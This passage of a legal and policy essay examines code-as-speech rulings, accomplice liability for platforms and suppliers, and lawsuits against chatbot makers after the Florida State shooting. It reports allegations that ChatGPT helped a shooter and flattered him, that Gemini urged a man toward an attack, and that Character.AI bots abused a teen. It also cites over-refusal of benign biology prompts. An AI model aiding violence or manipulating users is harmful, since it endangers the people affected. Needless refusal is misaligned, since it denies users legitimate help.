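Defense Distributed relied on a line of cases that began with the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein. In the 1990s he wanted to publish an encryption algorithm, a paper explaining it, and the source code of a program that used it. PBS's *Is Code Free Speech?* reports that the government required him to apply for a license for all three. Source code is the version of a program that people can read, and software converts it into object code, which is meant for machines.

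In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit held that encryption source code, as cryptographers use it, is expressive because they write it to state their ideas precisely and let colleagues check them. A dissenting judge called the code a "building tool" whose ultimate purpose is to encrypt messages. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place, so the ruling is not binding. People still cite it as an origin of the slogan "code is speech". In 2000 the Sixth Circuit went further and treated all source code as protected, comparing it to a musical score that only musicians can read.

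The Third Circuit, which hears appeals from New Jersey, ruled on this question in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* on February 12, 2026. Judge Cheryl Ann Krause wrote for a unanimous court that the First Amendment covers some code, but that the slogan "code is speech" gives no "blanket protection". She reasoned that code, unlike a musical score, can have a purely functional use because it can make a machine act. Borrowing a comparison from the law professor Orin Kerr, she wrote that robbing a bank may be the most instructive way to teach someone bank robbery, but nobody has a First Amendment right to rob one.

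Under her test, whoever claims protection has to show that the particular use of the code expresses or communicates ideas. Courts should consider:

- what kind of code it is, such as source code or object code
- how people use it in context
- who is communicating with whom, for example one programmer with another, or a person with a machine
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea, or both
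- what it communicates, if anything

Bernstein's source code would probably pass, because he wrote it for other cryptographers to read. A file that goes straight from a website to a printer might not, though the same file could pass if engineers were studying and discussing the design. Code that fails gets no First Amendment protection, and the government can sometimes justify restricting code that passes. In 2001, for example, the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the law was aimed at what the program did.

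Krause did not apply the test to the gun files because Defense Distributed had not explained in its complaint which files a printer could use or what they communicated, and the company had turned down a chance to add those facts. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the ruling as partly good news for technology companies, since it confirmed that code can qualify as speech.

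The group's lawyers have asked the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling. Blackman and Flores (2026) argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that Krause considered function too early. Threats and incitement have practical effects too, but courts treat them as speech and then ask whether the government may punish them. They think function should likewise matter only at that later stage. This is a good argument about courts, because under Krause's rule a state could restrict an unfamiliar type of file without giving any reason unless the publisher first proved that the file was expressive.

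Blackman and Flores also argue that the gun files "do not self-execute", since printing a gun takes other software, equipment, materials and human judgment. This argument holds for a design that still needs a lot of work, but it is less persuasive for a file that is ready to print. In the DVD case, the Second Circuit had said that a momentary human action, such as a click, does not make a program's function more like speech.

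Within two weeks, a Florida court adopted Krause's test in a dispute between California and CTRLPew, another distributor of gun files. The Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey filed its opposition to the petition on November 25, 2026. As of early December, the justices had not decided whether to hear the case.

### A fixed limit for mass-casualty weapons

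A user's stated plans should usually affect how a model responds, but a model should decline any request for help making a weapon that could kill tens of thousands of people, whatever the user says.

The arithmetic of over-refusal shows why. If each death again counts as a loss of $10 million, 20,000 deaths come to $200 billion. Suppose each lawful user would gain $1,000 from the answer, and every malicious user would carry out an attack on that scale because of it. Refusing would be right even if only one user in 200 million was malicious. But nearly all malicious users would fail. If one in 10,000 succeeded, refusing would be right only if more than about one user in 20,000 was malicious.

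A developer can't tell which of these figures is closer to the truth, and a user's explanation hardly helps, because an attacker can also claim to be a vaccine researcher. A fixed limit also protects the model from persuasion. If the model's answer depended on the user's explanation, an attacker could keep inventing new ones until one worked.

*The Progressive*'s case is weak evidence that such refusals prevent disasters, since the article came out and Warren may well have overestimated the danger. But a refusal is less restrictive than Warren's order, which barred an editor from discussing his own article. A user who is refused can still publish, do research and ask someone else.

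The limit should be narrow, covering help with designing, producing or using such weapons but not their history, the treaties that restrict them, the treatment of victims, or most of the underlying science. Volokh fears that courts will widen narrow limits, and Claude Opus 4.7's refusals of benign biology prompts suggest that the same can happen in models. If a limit on biological weapons spreads to biology in general, students and doctors will lose a lot of useful help.

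Volokh's wording could help prevent this. When a model refuses a type of question under the fixed limit, its developer can ask whether an answer could realistically contribute to tens of thousands of deaths in one incident. Help with a pistol or a pipe bomb could not do so. The model may still have good reason to refuse such a request, but the reason should be about that particular request.

Some researchers do need dangerous details. Volokh imagines a system in which scientists with government permission share such work among themselves. A developer could similarly offer a separate service to laboratories after checking their identity and safeguards. The public chatbot could still have a fixed limit, because these checks would happen outside the conversation. Some AI companies' published rules already include fixed limits on help with these weapons.

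### Output that does something when run

Krause used her distinction between expressive and functional code to decide when the First Amendment applies, but a developer can also use it to judge how much work an answer leaves for the user. Someone who reads an explanation has to understand it and then do the remaining work, and many people with bad intentions will give up or make mistakes. A finished file can remove most of that work.

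For example, a model could help with a software flaw in any of these ways:

- It explains why this type of flaw is dangerous.
- It writes a demonstration that works only on a practice program.
- It writes exploit code, which uses the flaw to break into real systems.
- It acts as an agent, using software tools to break into a system itself.

The subject is the same each time, but the result depends less and less on the user's skill. When an AI agent acts, there may be no human step left. Blackman and Flores quote an earlier Second Circuit ruling about software designed to work "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". An agent that breaks into a hospital's network fits that description, and a user who changes their mind a minute later may be too late to stop it.

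Functional output therefore deserves closer scrutiny, but not automatic refusal. Most code is harmless, and security staff sometimes need a working exploit to confirm that a repair worked. The model can consider what the output would do when run, whose system or property it would affect, and whether something safer would serve a lawful user equally well. A company that wants to know whether its server has a particular flaw may need only a program that checks for it. Before an agent tests a real system, the developer can require evidence of the owner's consent, which is usually easier to verify than the user's motives.

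The same approach works for printed guns. A student writing about New Jersey's law may want to know why these guns are hard to trace and how states regulate them, and a model can explain both without giving her a ready-to-print file. A hobbyist who wants one for a lawful project does lose something if the model declines. But the file would work equally well for someone legally barred from buying a gun, who would no longer need the skill to design one.

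The distinction has limits. Volokh points out that even if courts treated source code as merely functional, descriptions of the same algorithm in ordinary language would remain, and these are dangerous "precisely because they communicate to humans". AI has also made it easier to turn a description into a program, since a user can ask a coding model to write code from a detailed explanation. A model that refuses to write an exploit but describes every step of it therefore prevents very little. For weapons that could kill tens of thousands of people, the fixed limit should cover explanations as well as files. Morland's article was only an explanation, and Warren feared that capable engineers would read it.

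## Twitter v. Taamneh: a general service that knows some users are criminals

The publishers of the hydrogen bomb article and the gun files chose what to release, whereas social media companies let billions of people post almost anything and know that some of these users are terrorists. In 2023 the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether this knowledge makes a company an accomplice to a terrorist attack.

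In 2017 Abdulkadir Masharipov killed Nawras Alassaf and 38 other people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on behalf of ISIS. Alassaf's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, which owns YouTube. They relied on a 2016 law that lets Americans injured by international terrorism collect damages from anyone who aids and abets an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". According to the official summary of the ruling, in Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family alleged that ISIS had used the platforms for years to recruit, raise money and spread propaganda, and that the companies knew this but did too little to remove the material.

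The justices ruled unanimously for the companies. They were interpreting the 2016 law rather than the First Amendment, so their reasoning is about when a helper shares the blame for a wrong, whether or not the help is speech.

### What makes a helper an accomplice

Congress had told courts to follow *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). In that case, a burglar named Bernard Welch killed a man during a break-in. Welch's partner, Linda Hamilton, kept his books and helped turn stolen jewelry and antiques into wealth that looked legitimate. Pillard (2026), in *Joshua Atchley, et al. v. AstraZeneca UK Limited, et al*, a later appeals court opinion, explains that Hamilton was liable for the killing although she did not know beforehand about the burglary, let alone the killing. The evidence suggested she knew she was helping with some kind of property crime at night, and violence was a foreseeable risk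 of that.

The *Halberstam* court listed six factors for judging whether help was substantial: the nature of the wrong, the amount of help, whether the helper was present, the helper's relationship with the wrongdoer, the helper's state of mind, and how long the help lasted. In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court treated these as ways to determine whether the helper's participation in the wrong was "conscious, voluntary, and culpable."

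The link between the help and the particular crime also matters. A mechanic who tunes a getaway car on the morning of a robbery, knowing which bank the gang has chosen, is closely linked to that robbery. If another mechanic services the gang's cars all year, knowing only that its members are criminals, his link to any one robbery is much weaker, so a court would want stronger proof that he meant to help.

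### Why the platforms won

The justices accepted that the companies knew they were playing some role in ISIS's activities. But the family did not allege that ISIS or Masharipov had used the platforms to plan the attack, or that the companies had given ISIS any special treatment. The recommendation algorithms matched ISIS videos with likely viewers just as they did any other videos. If that were enough for liability, the companies would be liable for aiding every ISIS attack in the world.

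Most of the complaint concerned what the companies had failed to do. The Nation's *The Supreme Court Has Decided Not to Break the Internet* quotes Justice Clarence Thomas's remark that the law has "long been leery" of treating "mere passive nonfeasance", or failing to act, as aiding and abetting. The justices knew of no duty requiring a communications company to cut off customers after discovering that they were using its service for crime. Without this limit, a phone company could be liable for any crime merely because it knew criminals used its phones.

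One allegation against Google did involve an action, approving ISIS videos for advertising and sharing the revenue with ISIS. This claim failed because the plaintiffs didn't specify how much money ISIS received or how many accounts Google had approved, so a better-documented claim might have survived. According to *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content* (2023), Justice Jackson joined the opinion but called it "narrow in important respects".

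On the same day, the Court sent back a similar suit over the 2015 Paris attacks, *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023). It declined to decide how Section 230, a law that protects websites from many suits over what their users post, applied to the claims.

### Gun makers and a mail-order pharmacy

Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers in 2021, alleging that they kept supplying dealers they knew were illegally selling guns to traffickers for the drug cartels. A federal law bars most suits over the criminal misuse of guns, so Mexico had to show that the manufacturers had aided and abetted the illegal sales. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Mexico had not shown this.

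Justice Kagan's opinion expressed "little doubt" that some illegal sales took place and that the gun manufacturers knew it. But Mexico did not identify any particular illegal sale or rogue dealer, and the manufacturers sold to distributors rather than directly to dealers. Knowing that some unidentified dealers break the law showed only indifference. Mexico also complained about products that cartels liked, such as military-style rifles and a pistol called "El Jefe". The Court answered that many law-abiding people buy these products too.

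Mexico also complained that the manufacturers had not imposed controls on their dealers, such as a ban on bulk sales. According to the official summary, "responsible manufacturers might well impose constraints" of this kind, but failing to do so is passive nonfeasance. Kagan wrote that a manufacturer "is not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that it fails to control (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025).

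Kagan contrasted Mexico's suit with *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), in which a mail-order pharmacy became an accomplice. The pharmacy knew about one customer, a doctor named Tate, and encouraged him to buy more. It supplied him with far more morphine than doctors typically ordered. As Pillard recounts, it also gave him special discounts on his biggest orders, even though officials had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source.

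### An internet provider with 163,000 warnings

Cox Communications, an internet provider, had much more specific information than the gun makers. In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record companies sent it more than 163,000 notices identifying accounts that appeared to be sharing music illegally. Cox's policy allowed 13 strikes. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, reports that it cut off only 32 subscribers for repeated copyright infringement in those two years, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

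The Supreme Court heard *Cox v. Sony* in December 2025 and ruled for Cox on March 25, 2026. Thomas wrote for seven justices that a service provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe. Copyright owners can prove that intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or offered a service "tailored to infringement", meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Cox had done neither, since it sent warnings and sold ordinary internet access.

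Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win, but for a narrower reason. After three notices about one house, Cox might be sure that someone would use the connection to infringe again, but it would not know whether that person was a parent, a teenager or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password. Cox also served hospitals, university housing and military bases, where hundreds of people might share a connection.

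Sotomayor objected that the majority's rule protects even a provider that knows exactly what a customer is doing. Mondaq's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* quotes her example of a company whose website "exclusively hosts illegally obtained copyrighted material". Under the new rule, a provider could knowingly sell that company an internet connection without liability. Ochoa makes a related criticism, based on a difference that Thomas did not address. The maker of a video recorder sells it once and never learns what the buyer records, whereas a service provider has a continuing relationship with the customer and can stop helping when it learns that a particular user intends to infringe.

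### When help stops being ordinary business

Pillard's opinion describes a stronger case. Victims of attacks in Iraq sued AstraZeneca, Pfizer and other medical companies for helping Jaysh al-Mahdi, a militia that controlled Iraq's health ministry and killed hundreds of Americans. The companies allegedly paid bribes, typically 20% of a contract's value, and added free drugs that the militia could sell. Their agents signed contracts at the ministry's headquarters, where armed fighters walked the halls and slogans read "Death to America".

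In January 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the suit go ahead. Judge Pillard reasoned that the companies had "bespoke dealings" with the militia, unlike a platform that treats a terrorist like any other user. She also held that the terrorism law requires a defendant to have helped knowingly, but not to have wanted the attacks to succeed. At that stage the judges had to assume the victims' allegations were true, so they did not decide whether the companies had done any of this.

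These rulings make it fairly clear that a company selling an ordinary product or service to the public does not become an accomplice merely because it knows that some unidentified customers are criminals. The effect of knowing about a specific customer is less settled and depends on the statute. Such knowledge wasn't enough for liability in *Cox*. It can be enough under the federal bomb-making law and in trademark law, where a 1982 Supreme Court decision makes a supplier responsible if it keeps supplying someone it knows is infringing. Ochoa expects defendants to use *Cox* to attack the trademark rule.

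### How a chatbot resembles a platform

A chatbot developer offers its product to everyone on the same terms and usually knows only in general that some users are planning crimes. In these respects it is like Twitter. This general knowledge is of very little help in judging whether a particular answer does more harm than good.

Suppose one in a million people who ask how nightclubs lay out their emergency exits is planning an attack. A developer with 10,000 such users has about a 1% chance of helping an attacker. A developer with 10 million can expect about ten attackers and is almost certain to help at least one. But each answer carries the same risk and has the same value for both developers. If being almost certain to help an attacker were a reason to refuse, the larger developer would have to turn away architects and nervous parents whom the smaller one could help, just because it had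 more users.

Weighing each answer's benefits against the harm it adds is a better guide. Suppose the answer would add an average of 0.01 deaths to an attack, and a death again counts as a loss of $10 million. The extra harm is then $100,000 per attacker, or 10 cents per person who asks. If the answer is worth even a dollar to an ordinary user, the model should give it.

General knowledge that some users are criminals can still justify refusing everyone when the request is for help with a mass-casualty weapon, or when almost nobody has a lawful use for the answer. An answer without lawful uses is close to what Justice Thomas meant by a service tailored to infringement.

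### Where the comparison fails

ISIS wrote its own posts, and the platforms carried them with little or no screening. A chatbot, however, composes its answer after processing the request. If it writes a plan for an attack, the plan comes from a system the developer built and runs, so it is hard to describe this as a failure to prevent something.

A developer could reply that its model answers everybody's questions, so a custom answer is ordinary business and nothing like the bribes in Pillard's case. It could add that no employee read the conversation and that it never wanted an attack. This is a serious argument about legal blame, and courts hearing suits against AI companies will have to decide how far *Taamneh* protects them. It is a much weaker argument about what the model should do, because a custom answer helps an attacker just as much when the model also writes them for millions of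 other people.

A chatbot can also have a much closer link to a particular crime than the platforms had in *Taamneh*, where the family could not connect them to the planning of the Reina attack. If a user tells a chatbot that he is going to attack a named club on Saturday and asks about its exits, his own messages connect the answer to the attack. If there is a one-in-ten chance that he means it, the expected harm from answering him, using the same figures as before, is $10,000 instead of 10 cents. The model should therefore refuse him, even though it should answer nearly everyone else who asks about exits.

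Refusing him also avoids most of the problem that troubled Sotomayor. Cutting off a household's internet connection punishes everyone in it, and the infringer may be a neighbor. A refusal affects only one request, and the person who typed the plan is very probably the one asking the next question. This is less certain if several people share an account and the plan comes from an old conversation.

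The distinction between acting and failing to prevent is still useful for the developer's other decisions. Writing the answer is an act. Not searching old conversations for signs of crime, not closing an account and not calling the police are failures to prevent, and *Taamneh* suggests that courts will be slow to punish them unless some other law creates a duty. But a failure to prevent harm can be wrong without being illegal, especially when prevention would place little burden on others. The developer can close the account of someone who has repeatedly asked for help with a murder without affecting other users, whereas having staff read everyone's conversations would greatly reduce their privacy.

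Some knowledge falls between the general and the specific. The size of Tate's orders gave the company in *Direct Sales* evidence about what he was doing, whatever he told it about his patients. A developer can notice when one account requests thousands of messages impersonating a bank, each addressed to a different person. One such message might be for staff training, but thousands are good evidence of fraud, even if the user never mentions a plan. The developer can stop that account and still help other people who want a sample for a training course.

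## Chatbots in court: Garcia v. Character Technologies and the Florida State University shooting suits

Because a chatbot composes its own answers, people who sue AI developers avoid one obstacle that stopped the family in *Taamneh*. But if a chatbot's answer counts as speech, the First Amendment limits when a court can make the developer pay for harm that the answer helped cause.

### Whether a chatbot's answer is speech

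The best-known ruling on this question came in a case about the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, an app for chatting with artificial characters. After he died in February 2024, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. According to Futurism, the suit alleged that the chatbots had sexually and emotionally abused him and that he had become an obsessive user.

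The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, to dismiss the case, mainly arguing that the chatbots' output was protected speech. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) explains that they compared the app's characters to the computer-controlled characters in video games. Conway refused on May 21, 2025. Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* quotes her as "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage". She thought the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (large language model) should count as speech.

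Some headlines made this sound broader than it was. Conway did not decide that chatbot output is unprotected, only that the defendants had not yet shown that it was protected. She also agreed that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, so the company could have tried again with more evidence. FIRE supported an appeal before trial in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). But the parties announced a settlement in January 2026, and no appeals court ruled on the question. Other judges are free to disagree with Conway. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a libel case, a Georgia judge had seemed to lean the other way earlier in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Are AI chatbots protected by the First Amendment?*

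In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Volokh, the law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson argued for free speech protection for AI output. Volokh restated the case in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024). He argues that the rights belong to the people who make and use a chatbot, not to the chatbot itself, since current programs "appear to have no self to express".

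A developer chooses the training data, adjusts the model with human feedback and builds in safeguards. Volokh compares this to a publisher who sets a newspaper's direction without writing the articles. The law professor Peter Salib disagrees, arguing in a passage Volokh quotes that developers "are not trying to create a system with outputs that communicate their own message", because the point of a model like GPT-4 is that it can produce almost any message.

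Four Supreme Court justices have raised a similar doubt. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts, Justice Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and tell it to remove hateful content. Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, asked whether AI decisions that even the programmers don't understand are as expressive as human ones. The justices didn't answer these questions, which were about removing posts rather than writing answers.

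Salib seems right about most individual answers. Nobody at OpenAI has a view on how to descale a particular kettle, so ChatGPT's advice on it doesn't really express OpenAI's message. The argument is weaker when a developer has deliberately trained its model to respond to a subject in a certain way. Refusals are the clearest example. A developer that has its model decline to write racist jokes has chosen what it is willing to publish, and a law requiring the model to write them would interfere with that choice.

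Volokh thinks the users' rights are a stronger basis for protection than the developer's. The Supreme Court has protected corporate speech and foreign propaganda largely for the sake of listeners. Readers also have a right to read Aristotle, even though he is dead and has no rights himself. If a state banned chatbots from criticizing the government, it would keep arguments from voters, regardless of who or what wrote them. Users also need chatbots to help them create their own speech. Courts have protected people who film the police in public because, although recording isn't itself speaking, it lets them say something later.

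Salib accepts that the First Amendment gives some protection to listening and to tools for speaking, but thinks this protection is weaker than the protection for speech itself. So he and Volokh mostly disagree about whether there has to be a human speaker. Volokh has the stronger argument on political censorship, because a ban on criticizing the government would be just as bad if no human had thought of the criticism first.

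Volokh's argument helps a developer much less when its model has helped a criminal. He wants chatbot output to have the same protection as human speech, with the same exceptions, so a court could still punish a libel or an unprotected threat. Whether the output is speech therefore matters most for answers that fall outside every exception but still helped someone do harm. If such an answer is speech, a judge may be reluctant to let a jury decide whether it was careless, as the judges were in *Winter*, the mushroom guide case. If it isn't speech, the developer is in much the same position as the maker of a faulty ladder.

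### Joshi v. OpenAI

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee and wounded five or six others. NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) gives five, while a photo caption on WBUR's page of the same title gives six. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student at the university, with murder and attempted murder. More than 200 AI messages are in evidence in his case.

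One of the dead was Tiru Chabba, who worked for the university's food service company. His widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in May 2026. The *Complaint* (Bell, Francis, Sellers and colleagues, 2026) alleges that Ikner had hundreds of chats with ChatGPT over several months. Many were about homework, exercise and dating. In others he described loneliness, bullying and depression, asked about suicide, or discussed Nazism and political violence.

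According to Joshi's lawyers, Ikner also asked about earlier school shootings, what makes a shooting national news, and when the student union was busiest. He uploaded photographs of guns, and ChatGPT identified the guns and explained how to use them. On the day of the attack, he allegedly asked how the country would react to a shooting at Florida State and what would happen to the shooter. The lawyers believe he was still asking how to operate a gun as he sat in his car near the union. OpenAI has not had a chance to test these allegations at trial, though the lawyers say many of them come from chat logs that the police obtained.

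The suit makes several claims against OpenAI:

- Negligence and gross negligence: OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and did so despite warnings about its models.
- Defective and negligent design: OpenAI could have built a safer ChatGPT, for example one that was better at recognizing a user's intent and sent alarming chats to a human reviewer.
- Failure to warn: OpenAI never told the public that ChatGPT could reinforce a user's delusions or help him plan violence.
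- Negligent entrustment: OpenAI let Ikner keep using ChatGPT when it should have known he was dangerous, much as someone might lend a car to a drunk friend.

A wrongful death claim rests on these, and a battery claim is against Ikner alone. Joshi did not sue OpenAI for aiding and abetting.

Her lawyers expect OpenAI to invoke Section 230, which protects websites from liability for their users' posts. They argue that OpenAI itself is responsible for creating ChatGPT's answers. Volokh, who is otherwise sympathetic to AI companies' free speech arguments, agrees that Section 230 doesn't cover text the company's own program composed.

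Bell and colleagues also argue that ChatGPT is a product and "not simply an 'idea' or 'information'", apparently to avoid rulings such as *Winter*. This is hard to reconcile with much of their case. If ChatGPT's answers helped Ikner, they did so because of the information in them, and the judges in *Winter* said that such information is not a product. The claim that ChatGPT should have alerted a human reviewer is different, because sending an alert is something the software does, not information it gives the user. But that claim is about a failure to act, and *Taamneh* suggests that courts will require some special duty before imposing liability for one.

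The lawyers argue that OpenAI voluntarily took on a duty to protect the public when it announced a mission to develop AI for the benefit of "all of humanity". It would be odd if publishing good intentions made a company liable to everyone, since the easiest way to avoid that liability would be to stop publishing them.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi responds that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI from the suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. News coverage up to early December mentions no ruling on the motion.

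Other people have sued over the same attack. The *Elizabeth Mall complaint* (2026), filed in July, also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Cross (2026) reported in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* that a survivor, Reese Gourley, sued in August.

### Florida's investigation and lawsuit

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, after prosecutors reviewed Ikner's chat logs. He said, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder." In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, the Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) explained that under state law a person who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. The office demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats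 to harm themselves or others, and on when the company reports crimes to the police.

Uthmeier's remark assumes that Ikner's questions made his plan clear, which is the point most in dispute. If they didn't, a human who had answered them would not face a murder charge. Similarly, a gun shop clerk who shows a customer how to work a shotgun isn't guilty of the murder the customer later commits, unless the clerk knew about the plan or wanted it to succeed. Uthmeier told reporters that he was unsure whether OpenAI had any criminal liability. NPR quotes him as promising to examine "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". Failing to do what one should have done can be negligence, but it would not normally make someone an accomplice to murder.

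On June 1, Florida also brought a civil suit against OpenAI and Altman, claiming that they knowingly released a dangerous product and hid its risks (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). The ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). The deception claims have an advantage over Joshi's because they concern what OpenAI told customers about ChatGPT and so depend much less on whether ChatGPT's own answers are speech.

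A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Uthmeier wants the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails from a third party (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). That request goes far beyond compensation for past harm. If a chatbot's answers are speech, OpenAI could object that parts of such an order are a prior restraint, like the one against *The Progressive*.

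The suit may affect what chatbots refuse to do even if Florida loses. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects it to serve as a "playbook" for other plaintiffs and to give lawmakers ideas about which chatbot behavior to ban.

### Neutral answers or a visible plan

*Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, by the journalist Elizabeth Nolan Brown in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that Joshi's suit is misguided. Brown goes through the alleged questions and finds an innocent reason for each. People ask how guns work because they hunt or want to protect themselves. Researchers and media critics study which shootings get attention. Asking when a campus building is busy is ordinary, and someone afraid of a shooting might well ask what would happen after one. Brown also objects to the word "advised", arguing that ChatGPT gave neutral information and did not recommend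 an attack.

OpenAI's defense is similar. A spokesperson told NPR that ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could find in public sources, and that it "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity".

Joshi's lawyers rely on the chats as a whole. They allege that these "cumulatively, would have led any thinking human to conclude" that Ikner was about to hurt people, and that ChatGPT failed "to connect the dots". Brown answers that Ikner could have asked his questions in separate sessions over weeks, mixed in with questions about homework and hairstyles. Nobody outside the case knows how much of the earlier chats ChatGPT could draw on. The lawyers point out that a few days before the shooting, it mentioned something Ikner had told it about his religion. This shows that it had some memory, but not that it remembered the chats about guns.

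A combination of innocent questions can be much more revealing than any one of them. Suppose that 80 million people use a chatbot and 80 of them are planning a shooting. Half the planners ask how a gun works, half ask about past shootings, and half ask when some building is crowded. Among everyone else, one person in 100 asks each question. A user who asks any one of them then has about a one in 20,000 chance of being a planner. If the three interests are unrelated within each group, 10 planners and 80 other people will ask all three questions, so a user who asks all three has a one in nine chance of being a planner.

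But the interests are related, as Brown's examples suggest. A student writing a paper on campus safety could easily ask all three questions. If ten times as many innocent people do so, the chance falls to one in 81. The assumed rate of one planner per million users is also probably much too high. With one per 100 million, the chance falls to about one in 8,000. That is still more than 12,000 times the chance for a random user, so the history is very informative, but the chance is far too low to support the conclusion attributed to "any thinking human".

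The last day's messages are much stronger evidence. A frightened student might ask what would happen after a shooting at his university, but would be less likely to ask what would happen to the shooter, and less likely still to then ask how to operate a gun. A hunter might ask about the gun but have no reason to ask the rest. The chat logs should show whether Ikner sent these messages in one conversation. If he did, a careful person reading along would probably have been alarmed before the end. If he sent them in separate chats that the model could not compare, Brown's reading is more convincing.

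The chats are harder to judge in hindsight, because Joshi's lawyers knew about the shooting when they chose which ones to describe. A fair test would be to mix Ikner's full logs with those of other lonely young men who asked about guns, and see whether people who don't know the outcome could pick out his.

### One message or the whole history

A model that judges each message separately would have answered nearly everything Ikner allegedly asked, and answering would be right for most people who send those messages. Judging messages separately is the easiest policy to apply and intrudes least on users, but it ignores evidence that any person in the conversation would notice.

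Judging the whole current conversation is clearly better than judging a single message, which is often too short to show what the user intends. WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting* quotes OpenAI as saying that it builds ChatGPT "to understand people's intent". Users can hardly be surprised that the model takes into account messages they have just written, since it already uses them to work out what a word like "it" refers to.

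It is harder to decide whether a model should consider a user's earlier conversations. A model that could search everything a user had ever typed for signs of danger would catch some plans that no single chat reveals. It would also treat a man who was depressed in March as a suspect when he asked about hunting rifles in October. Most people who think about suicide never attack anyone, as Brown points out, and some would stop confiding in a chatbot that treated those thoughts as a sign of danger. Ikner's alleged interest in extreme politics is also poor evidence of danger, for the reasons that made Volokh distrust juries.

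A reasonable compromise is to let the model use the same memory for safety that it uses to be helpful. If it can bring up a user's religion and exercise routine, it should also consider that he talked last week about shooting his classmates. If the user has turned memory off, or the developer doesn't offer it, the model should use only the current chat. Old messages should count for much only if they are specific. A stated wish to hurt someone should carry over to a new chat, but a gloomy mood or an unpopular opinion should not.

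The model also has options between a full answer and a refusal. When a user who has talked about suicide asks how to load a gun, the model can ask whether he is safe and how to reach someone who could help, and leave out the loading instructions. If a suspicion has only a one in 8,000 chance of being right, this response is better than an accusation, and it is also useful if the danger is to the user himself. Bell and colleagues complain that ChatGPT gave Ikner a suicide hotline only twice despite his many questions about suicide, though it also advised him to see a therapist.

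Brown thinks refusals would not have prevented the attack, because a simple internet search would have given Ikner the same facts. This is probably right about the facts, and according to the suit, Ikner already had access to his stepmother's guns, so the uplift from ChatGPT's answers was small. Joshi's lawyers argue that months of friendly, flattering conversation made him bolder. If so, the tone of the replies mattered more than their content, and a model that refused every question about guns while praising him for everything else might have done no better. But the lawyers offer little evidence of what he was thinking, and he had many other influences.

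Brown's best argument is that developers who fear liability for murder will send the police the names of people who ask about guns, mental health or historical violence. The police would waste time on useless reports, innocent people would get frightening visits, and some users would switch to foreign chatbots whose developers ignore American police. If each reported user had a one in 8,000 chance of planning violence, officers would have to question about 8,000 people to find one who was. Review by a trained employee takes away some of the user's privacy but doesn't send police to their home, so a developer can justify it on weaker evidence.

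A suit filed in North Carolina in November 2026 alleges that a chatbot supplied a "personalized plan" for a murder. If it did, the problem would be visible in the answer itself, as it was in *Hit Man*, and even a model that considered each message separately should have refused. NPR describes another suit, filed in March, in which a dead man's family accuses Google's Gemini of pushing him to "stage a mass casualty attack" near Miami's airport. That allegation is closer to incitement than to instruction. Google replied that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence and had referred the man to a crisis hotline many times.

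### The gap in intent

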